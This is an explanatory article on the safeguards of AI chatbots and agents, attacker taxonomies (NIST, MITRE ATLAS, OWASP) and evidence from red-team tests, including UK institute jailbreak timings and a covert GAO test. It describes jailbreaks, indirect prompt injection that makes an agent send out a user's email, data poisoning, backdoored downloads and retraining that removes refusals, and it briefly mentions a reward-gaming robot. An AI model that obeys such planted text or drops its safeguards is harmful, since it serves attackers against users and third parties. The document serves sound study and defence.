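# Security risks of AI systems: attacks that exploit weaknesses in safety mechanisms

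## What are AI safeguards, and who attacks them?

AI safeguards are measures developers take to stop people from using AI systems to cause harm. They include training a chatbot to refuse certain requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them. Most of the published work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software and explain laboratory procedures. These abilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both harmless and harmful ends, as when a security tester and a thief want the same program.

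In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Other attackers tamper with the model itself, or plant text where an AI system will read it. In everyday speech, safety is protection from harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection from harm by an adversary. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two in AI.

### The path of a harmful request

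Suppose someone with an ordinary account on a commercial chatbot asks for help making a biological weapon. Developers use several safeguards against such requests because they expect each one to fail some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence in depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring.

Developers can limit what a person can access before that person types anything. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how they can verify who their users are, sort them into tiers with different permissions, and release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers would at first get help with advanced cybersecurity work from the company's new model, and that wider access for defenders would follow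 through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards for biology. The person in the example has not passed any such check, so they get the public version.

The request then reaches a classifier, a separate AI model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, the system re-routes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that can give a malicious person less help. To build the classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed from restricted content, and develops training data from it.

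It is hard to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four bands. Plainly harmful work such as ransomware is at one end, and debugging is at the other. The middle bands cover high-risk activities such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and low-risk ones such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Professional testers routinely write exploits too. They differ from criminals in having authorisation, but the text of a request is poor evidence of that. Classifiers also miss things, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick them. The company therefore sets them to fire on many requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. This produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

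If the classifier lets the request through, the main model may still refuse. After its first stage of training, on vast quantities of text, a language model has no built-in safety behaviour. Developers add it in a second stage, using methods that the Frontier Model Forum lists. They show the model examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and train it to respond the same way. They also have people compare alternative answers, and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers using written principles.

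If the model starts to answer anyway, a classifier can read the answer as it is generated. Anthropic can block a response before it starts or partway through, and it charges users for some blocked requests, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Developers can also monitor the model's internal computations with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces while it works. A probe costs much less to run than a second language model. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT‑5.6, the predecessor of Astra.

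Developers can act on accounts after a conversation ends. They search their records for patterns that no single message reveals, and their responses range from a warning to a ban or, in severe cases, a report to the police. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so the same question can get different answers from different users. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. In that half-year it also reported 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. These totals cover every breach of the company's terms, including its rules on where people may use the service, so they are a poor guide to the number of attacks.

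All of these layers depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere, without the classifiers or the accounts, and can retrain it to stop refusing. This is why OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the finished model, GPT‑6 Astra, lists stricter isolation of internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in development. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the developer has deliberately given up this control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, adds that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts.

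Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities without its safeguards by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised attempts at this by Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the technical report on DeepSeek's R1 model describes no such training, though it acknowledges that some AI-generated text may have entered the data.

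### Refusal as a learned tendency

A bank's website stops customers from overdrawing because a programmer wrote an instruction that compares the withdrawal with the balance. If the instruction contains a mistake, an engineer can find and correct it. A language model's refusals don't come from a line of code like this. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), people explicitly program the control structure of ordinary software, whereas an AI system acquires its own through training and stores it in "inscrutable weights". Rescorla adds that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very similar to its training examples, and that the same input may produce different answers.

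Refusal therefore comes in degrees, and developers report it as a rate. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a password check that let through 8.5 per cent of wrong passwords would be unacceptable.

An attacker needs only one success. If a model refuses a given request 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower. Because attackers can keep trying, developers pair refusals with account monitoring, which uses the record left by failed attempts.

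Current refusal training also changes a model's surface behaviour without removing its dangerous abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An attacker therefore only has to find a context in which the model's tendency to refuse is weak. Developers can train against each jailbreak they discover, but the possible wordings are endless, and a model trained to be too cautious starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

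The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between models' scores on a standard test of ability and their resistance to attack in a public competition (an R² of 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money that a developer puts into them.

Developers try to remove dangerous abilities from AI models, for example by filtering training data. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this filtering as one of five current practices, along with refusal training and similar methods, monitoring, access control and testing before release. But a filter that removed everything useful to a weapon-maker would also remove much that a vaccine researcher needs, and a model can sometimes infer the missing pieces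 from what is left. Developers can also try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but many of these attempts mask the knowledge without removing it, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes. In most cases, therefore, the dangerous ability stays in the model and safeguards govern its use.

### The attackers

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who it has to stop. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and knowledge they have. Refusal training may be enough against a bored teenager, but it does very little against someone who has downloaded the model's weights.

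Many people who try to get around a safeguard mean no harm. Some are curious about the limits. Others are annoyed because models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which Rescorla observes gives users a reason to try again with more persuasive wording. These people have an ordinary account and whatever tricks they can find online. They matter to security mainly because people with worse motives can use the tricks they publish.

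Criminals want money, and they can use a model for labour and expertise they would otherwise have to hire. Their skill varies considerably. If the safeguards of a commercial service get in their way, they can switch to an open-weight model, but they must then supply their own computing power and accept somewhat worse results than the best models produce.

Groups working for states have more skill and patience, and their aims extend to espionage, sabotage and weapons. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company's own view is that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology significant uplift, meaning help beyond what other available means provide. It expects sophisticated actors to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, the easiest disguise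 when knowledge is dual-use. A state group may also be able to target the model's parameters directly.

Insiders, such as employees, do not need a jailbreak if they can copy the model's weights or change a classifier's settings. Rescorla also counts the provider as a possible attacker, since a malicious company could misuse its customers' data or give them false answers. The provider therefore belongs in a customer's threat model too.

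The last group attacks by writing text that an AI system will later read, without talking to the chatbot. This became a serious problem with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, over many steps. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the system reads. Rescorla gives the example of an email that causes an agent summarising it to send the user's correspondence to an attacker. Banning the user's account would only punish the victim. Other outsiders use data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves.

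### From accidents to misuse

AI safety research at first treated deliberate attacks as a side issue. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda for the field, focuses on accidents, defined as unintended harm from poorly designed systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or disable its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Neither failure involves an attacker. The paper mentions security and abuse near the end, with a line each in a list of related problems.

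Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined the intentional use of AI to do harm, which it contrasted with the unintended harm studied in the safety literature. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford and has 26 authors, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. Spear phishing, for instance, uses fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, and researching and writing them had until then taken skilled labour. The report urged AI researchers to borrow practices from computer security, including red teaming, in which people are given permission to act as attackers to find weaknesses.

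The two subjects were already hard to separate. Brundage and colleagues listed flaws in the design of an autonomous system's goals among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, citing the 2016 paper on accidents. In a footnote to that paper, Amodei and colleagues distinguished two kinds of hostile act. They used "security" for attacks against a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recogniser, and "abuse" for attacks carried out with a system the adversary controls, such as one trained to break into websites. Later classifications, including the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, make finer distinctions.

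## How are threats to and from AI systems classified?

Amodei and colleagues divided hostile acts by who controls the AI system. Today it is more common to divide them by the system's role. In an AI-enabled threat, the attacker uses AI as a tool, such as a chatbot that writes convincing emails for a fraudster or malicious code for a hacker. In an AI-targeted threat, the attacker targets the AI system itself. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, described one such case, in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million.

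MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, which it modelled on ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a database of the methods hackers use against computer systems in general, including those that use AI as a tool. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-enabled techniques among the additions of October 2026, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

An attack on an AI system's safeguards counts as both a threat to the system and a threat from it. Suppose a criminal wants ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a chatbot refuses to write it. The criminal has to attack the chatbot with a jailbreak before using it against, say, a hospital. The jailbreak defeats the chatbot developer's defences, but the hospital suffers the harm, even if it uses no AI. If the developer had installed no safeguards, the criminal would not have needed a jailbreak,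 and the threat would have been purely AI-enabled. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe how developers across the industry give attackers new targets as they add technical protections against misuse.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication with authors from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It is named after the field that studies attacks exploiting the way machine-learning systems learn from data. Specialists in machine learning and in computer security had been using different words for the same things, and NIST wanted to give them a common vocabulary. Using it is voluntary. NIST publishes its practical tools separately, including a software platform for testing AI systems and sets of security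 controls for language models and agents (NIST, 2026).

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Threats to AI systems can be classified by whether the system is predictive or generative. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Much of the older research concerns predictive systems. A typical attack on these is evasion, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the system misclassifies it. In one well-known case, a vision system classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

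An AI system's life cycle has a training stage and a deployment stage. For a language model, the training stage includes any fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts the model to a purpose. One company often trains a model that others adapt and build into products, so a flaw that an attacker plants during the original training can reach the customers of every product built on that model.

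NIST classifies an attacker's goal by which property of the system they want to violate, and it applies three properties long used in computer security to both types of AI. In an availability breakdown, the attacker prevents other people from getting timely and consistent access to the system, for instance by planting text that makes the model do a long task before it answers. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what they want, such as a false summary or a recommendation for a fraudulent product. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as a user's emails, the documents a company has connected to its chatbot, or details of the model's parameters. Security specialists would normally call the loss of a company's model parameters a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues follow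 machine-learning researchers in using "privacy" for both personal data and trade secrets.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement. The attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used, such as refusal training or standing instructions that forbid certain topics. According to Cisco, whose staff co-wrote the taxonomy, the previous edition already had this extra category for generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues do not divide it by type of harm, because attackers use much the same techniques whatever the restriction forbids. If a chatbot is supposed to refuse both weapons advice and rude limericks, tricking it into producing either is the same kind of attack.

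NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker on generative AI may have:

- Control of training data: the attacker can insert or alter some of the examples from which the model learns. Data poisoning depends on this.
- Query access: the attacker can send requests to the model and receive answers, as any customer of a chatbot can. Some services also show how probable the model considered each word, which gives an attacker more to work with.
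- Resource control: the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is in use. This makes indirect prompt injection possible.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, either in a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for further training that removes a model's refusals.

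Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by using it. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since the attacker needs only the ordinary interface. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how well a system withstands worst-case adversaries, including those who know its defences in detail.

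The following table places three cases in the scheme. All of them involve generative AI.

| Case | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden help | Deployment | Misuse enablement | Query access | Usually black-box |
| A stranger plants instructions on a web page that someone else's AI assistant reads | Deployment | Integrity violation, privacy compromise or availability breakdown | Resource control | Usually black-box |
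| Someone downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing | Training (fine-tuning) | Misuse enablement | Model control | White-box or gray-box |

The chatbot user is easy to classify under the scheme. The planted web page could serve any of three goals, because its hidden text could make the assistant write a false summary, send out private files or stop working properly.

The retrained model is harder to classify because the attacker resumes training after the developer has finished it and released the model. The attacker's knowledge can also be classified in two ways. Vassilev and colleagues write that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access", but under their own definition for predictive AI, an attacker who has the parameters without the training data is mounting a gray-box attack. Few developers of large models publish much about their training data. If the attacker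 plants a backdoor in the model and offers it to others as a free download, the goal changes too, and the attack becomes model poisoning, an integrity violation whose victims are the people who install the model.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE organises ATLAS around the steps of an attack. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 version defines 16 tactics, from reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about an AI system, to impact, in which they manipulate, disrupt or destroy it (MITRE, 2026). At the level of tactics, an attack on an AI system looks much like an attack on any other computer system, since 14 of the 16 refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it, for example by training a substitute model to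 practise on.

Security teams can use ATLAS to assess threats and plan red teaming. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and to identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Such work needs an up-to-date catalogue, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. By August 2026, EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. NIST revises its taxonomy less often. Vassilev has described it as "maintained annually", but the 2025 edition followed one dated 2023.

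The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes two lists for application developers, each containing ten major risks. One covers products based on language models, with prompt injection ranked first, and the other covers agents. Each entry describes a weakness and ways to prevent it. A small development team can work through ten entries before releasing a product, but working through 170 techniques would be hard.

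The three organisations define jailbreaks differently. NIST classifies a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack", in which the system's main user attacks it only through the input. OWASP treats it as a form of prompt injection. According to MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Jailbreak*, attackers can also jailbreak a model by changing its weights or removing its guardrails, which NIST classifies separately as fine-tuning circumvention. The retrained open-weight model in the table therefore counts as a jailbreak under MITRE's definition but not under NIST's.

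NIST and MITRE also disagree about where a jailbreak belongs in an attack. NIST treats misuse as one of the attacker's goals. MITRE has no tactic specifically for misuse, and describes a jailbreak as a way to evade defences, gain higher permissions or control an agent remotely. MITRE's approach suits a company with a chatbot connected to its own files, because the company needs to know what an intruder might do next. NIST's is more useful to a developer testing whether its model refuses harmful requests, because a successful jailbreak is a failure of the safeguard whatever the user does afterwards.

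OWASP's 2025 list for language models has the widest scope. It includes misinformation, which covers a model's own mistakes, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than its task requires. An attacker can exploit either weakness, but both can also cause harm when no attacker is involved.

### Taxonomies for agents

Attacks on agents are harder to classify because one attack can pass through many components. Suppose an agent reads an email containing false payment details, saves them in its memory and uses them a month later to pay a bill. This involves the email, the memory and the payment tool, and two surveys from 2026 differ on how to record such an attack.

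Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and put each one in exactly one class, according to its decisive mechanism. Their eight classes are:

1. prompt injection and hijacking of the agent's actions;
2. attacks on tools and on the connections between tools and agents;
3. poisoning of an agent's memory or of the documents it retrieves;
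4. attacks that depend on communication between agents;
5. backdoors;
6. attacks on agents that operate a computer or write code;
7. attacks through add-ons and other reusable components;
8. manipulation of goals, tasks and plans.

The false payment details would count as memory poisoning if the attack could not work without the saved entry. Instructions hidden in a web page and in an email can count as the same attack, because in both cases the model fails to separate instructions from data. But two attacks that arrive in the same file count as different attacks if one requires the agent to follow a written instruction and the other requires it to run a program. Truong-Le and colleagues separately record other features, including where the attack enters, what activates it and what the attacker wants to achieve.

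In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) object to classifying threats along a single dimension, because this can hide the route an attack takes through a system. Drawing on 66 studies, they describe each threat with four sets of labels, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the set of components affected, B the boundaries across which the attack enters or spreads, P the security properties it violates, and A the agent designs on which researchers have tested it. Each set can contain several labels, so the payment attack could be listed under both memory and tools. A design missing from A may still be vulnerable, because its absence means only that the reviewed studies did not report testing the threat on it.

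Assigning each attack to a single class makes attacks easier to count. Truong-Le and colleagues could report that attacks on tools and their connections formed the largest class, although more papers covered prompt injection. But someone has to judge which mechanism was decisive, and careful readers can differ. Truong-Le and colleagues had people code the sources independently and then resolved the disagreements.

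Baek and colleagues avoid that choice, but their labels do not record the order of events. The labels "memory" and "tools" do not show which the attacker reached first, so they only partly solve the problem that Baek and colleagues raise. Truong-Le and colleagues record order in a separate six-stage life cycle that runs from the insertion of malicious material to detection and recovery.

Both surveys leave out ordinary jailbreaks. Truong-Le and colleagues include only attacks with some security effect beyond an undesirable text response. Baek and colleagues exclude jailbreak studies unless the attack involves an agent-specific feature, such as memory or tool use. Neither taxonomy therefore covers the case of a person getting weapons advice from a chatbot, although it fits NIST's definition of misuse enablement exactly.

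### Overlaps and omissions

In NIST's scheme, a direct prompting attack can serve all four goals: wasting computing power, corrupting an answer, revealing private data or producing forbidden help. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list the technique more than once. They also describe attacks that combine goals, such as hidden instructions that make a model get personal information from its user and then leak it. These overlaps do little harm in a shared vocabulary, but adding up incidents by goal would count some of them twice.

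NIST's taxonomy also excludes failures without an adversary, such as design flaws that make a system inaccurate. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to an innocent question, its safeguard has failed, but the failure is out of scope because nobody attacked the system. The taxonomy excludes traditional cyberattacks too, such as breaking into a company's server and copying a model. It does cover model extraction, in which an attacker works out part of a model's design by sending it queries.

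Much harmful use of AI systems involves no attack on them. Misuse enablement requires the attacker to circumvent a restriction. A scammer who asks a chatbot to translate an ordinary-looking message does not circumvent one, and neither does a criminal who uses an open-weight model released without safeguards. Even a complete record of attacks on AI systems would therefore leave out some AI-enabled harm.

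None of these schemes measures how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by both the threat and the severity of the outcome, but they deliberately do not address how organisations should make decisions about it. OWASP's contributors chose the ten risks they consider priorities.

MITRE comes closer with its maturity ratings, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to set priorities. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "demonstrated" if testers have used it against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. These ratings reflect the evidence for a technique and can be a poor guide to its danger. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE gives the highest rating to acquiring public AI artifacts, such as datasets and models that anyone can download, while a very harmful attack tried only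 in a laboratory would get the lowest.

The number of published attacks in a class depends on what researchers choose to study, so it doesn't measure likelihood either. Most of the evidence in the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely concerned attacks on single agents, but they warn that the gaps in this evidence reflect their selection of studies and may not exist in the wider literature. That literature includes more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024, according to a count by Vassilev and colleagues.

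Classifying AI-enabled attacks by technique has a similar weakness. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped attacks that Anthropic had investigated over a year onto ATT&CK. Its findings challenge the practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the range of their techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) attributes this to automation, saying that attackers can use AI to link many parts of an operation together, so the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk groups work less well. In June 2026, the company concluded that ATT&CK did not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous. MITRE added its new AI-enabled techniques four months later, which may meet part of the criticism.

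## How often do users get past the safeguards of deployed models?

None of these classifications records how often an attack works. Most published evidence on jailbreaks comes from testers who pose as malicious users and report whether they got past the safeguards and how long it took. This doesn't measure how often ordinary users succeed. Even the companies can measure that only in part, because their counts of refusals and banned accounts leave out jailbreaks they didn't notice. Testers also tend to be more skilled and patient than most people who attempt jailbreaks, but they can establish how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard and whether that amount is growing.

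### Why refusal fails

Developers train a model by rewarding it for being helpful, which mostly means doing what the user asks, and for refusing dangerous requests. In most conversations only one of these goals applies, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a nurse may ask what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and someone who wants to poison a relative may ask the same question in the same words. The model can't check who is asking, so it has to infer the purpose from the conversation, which is partly written by the user. Because refusal is a learned tendency, a user is more likely to get an answer by making a dangerous request look more like an ordinary one.

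Models also fail to refuse harmful requests because their safety training doesn't cover everything they can do. The first stage of training uses a huge amount of text and gives a model abilities that nobody specifically chose. Safety training uses far fewer examples, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. A model may therefore refuse a request in a familiar context but fail to recognise the same kind of request in a new one. Developers can add the missed case to the training once they know about it, but the next model will have new abilities that require more safety examples.

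A similar gap can exist between a model and the classifier that checks its conversations. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences have not improved with it, because it may understand exchanges that a weaker monitoring model cannot. That would help explain why the institute found so little relation between capability and resistance to attack.

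### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards by having its own experts attack their systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies distinguishes them from one-off lapses in which a model says something toxic. A harmful project such as making a weapon takes many exchanges with a model, including questions that arise only when something has gone wrong. An attacker whose trick works only once would need a new one for the next question, and every failure adds to the record that may get the account banned. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for many of these questions.

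The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The accuracy matters because a jailbreak that confused the model would be of little use to an attacker.

If every system can be broken, the effort required is a more informative measure. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute estimates that the second took about 40 times as long, and expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same.

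This is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much stronger in a short time. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since it compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The figures also measure how long it took to make the model comply at a high rate, and the institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because a compliant answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Seven hours is one working day, which would deter someone who is merely curious, but hardly a state weapons programme or anyone who can get the finished jailbreak from somebody else.

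### Why some systems and topics are better protected

The institute found that some very recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. To explain the difference, it points to how much money and effort a company puts into its defences and which products get the most advanced ones. Two models from the same developer may therefore have different protection, so a customer cannot infer much from the company's name.

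Topic also makes a large difference, and the institute often found systems much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. Some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, cover only one kind of request, so a strong monitor for biology does not protect against fraud. Some subjects are also easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about them. A developer can block most detailed questions about enhancing a pathogen and inconvenience only a few scientists, but blocking every question about software flaws would make the product useless to programmers. Coverage is uneven even within one subject, and the institute found malicious requests that a system answered without a jailbreak.

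The third difference is the type of access. People who use a chatbot on its website face all the safeguards, while business customers may get an interface that lacks some of them, or be able to fine-tune the model on their own data. The institute found that such access can introduce weaknesses that are difficult to fix. Attacks on open-weight models took very little time, about as long as attacks on the less well defended closed systems.

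### Results from 2026

The institute (AISI) has continued to find universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it announced an automated method of generating them that works against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the number of hours experts need to break a safeguard becomes a less reliable measure of its strength.

The institute's later tests of OpenAI's models focused on cyberattacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks the model carries out as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check how well the final ones worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

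The institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation for the model. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

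The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in the earlier report are not directly comparable, because the tests covered different subjects. Six hours might be an improvement, since cybersecurity is the harder subject to defend and the testers have had more practice. The results suggest that a developer can fix each jailbreak that testers report, but that a skilled team can usually find another within a working day or so.

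### The covert test by the Government Accountability Office

The institute's testers are specialists, and the companies know about their work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, wanted to know what a person with an ordinary account could get from a model. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

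GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots in the United States as of April 2026. After discussions with experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them A to D. It has not published which letter stands for which company.

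Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on the free versions and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts, taken from published sources including NIST, MITRE and academic studies, failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, adapting their messages to each chatbot's replies. They had decided in advance to stop a test once they had potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

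The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four chatbots. In each test, investigators triggered the chatbot's safeguards, which refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but they got past them with what GAO describes as common techniques. All four chatbots supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

Some safeguards acted too late to stop the investigators from reading the answers. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the conversations the following day. GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or a fault caused the deletions. A late suspension can still be useful if the developer alerts the police in time.

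GAO checked the material through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It did not build or attack anything, and it left some steps unverified because of safety and time constraints. Brinsa explains that by "viable", GAO meant only that someone who had the information could probably act on it. Whether a plan would succeed also depends on things like the weather and the police. The checks found mistakes too, and Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions errors about the layout of the places concerned.

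None of the four companies rejected GAO's findings outright. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said it was working to improve safety with every release. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO withheld specific results from the public version to prevent misuse, but shared its findings with companies that asked for them. It has not reported repeating the test on the newer models, so the improvements are known only from the companies' own statements.

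The four tests show that people without special access could bypass the safeguards of four leading products in the spring of 2026, since one success per product is enough to establish that. Four tests are far too few to estimate a success rate. If the true chance of success in a test of this kind were only one half, all four would still succeed about one time in sixteen. Each chatbot was tested only once, and one success in one test is compatible with almost any rate. Readers also cannot use the results to rank the companies, even with the letters decoded, because a chatbot that did badly on one scenario might have done well on the other.

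The test also does not show how a real novice would fare. The false identities affected what the companies could see, but the person typing was a professional investigator who had read the literature on jailbreaks. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience and the topic. Both scenarios were also outside biology, where the institute saw the most progress.

A tester who had tried only the published prompts, all of which failed, would have reported that all four chatbots were safe. Many automated tests likewise send a fixed list of prompts and count the refusals. A developer can do well on such a test by training the model against the attacks on the list, but an attacker who reads the refusal and tries something else is much harder to defend against.

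### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Later that month, the company was under a US government directive to keep foreign nationals from using the model, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Anthropic based its case for the strength of the model's safeguards partly on a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It said participants had worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

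The bounty's thousand hours without a universal jailbreak look very different from the institute's six or seven hours. If every hour of work had the same small chance of producing one, that result would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about three per thousand hours, or one every 330 hours. But hours are not interchangeable, because a hundred people who each spend ten hours on the same well-known ideas try a much narrower range of attacks than a specialist team that spends a thousand hours building on its own results. The bounty shows that Fable 5 withstood considerable effort, but its result is only loosely comparable with the institute's figures.

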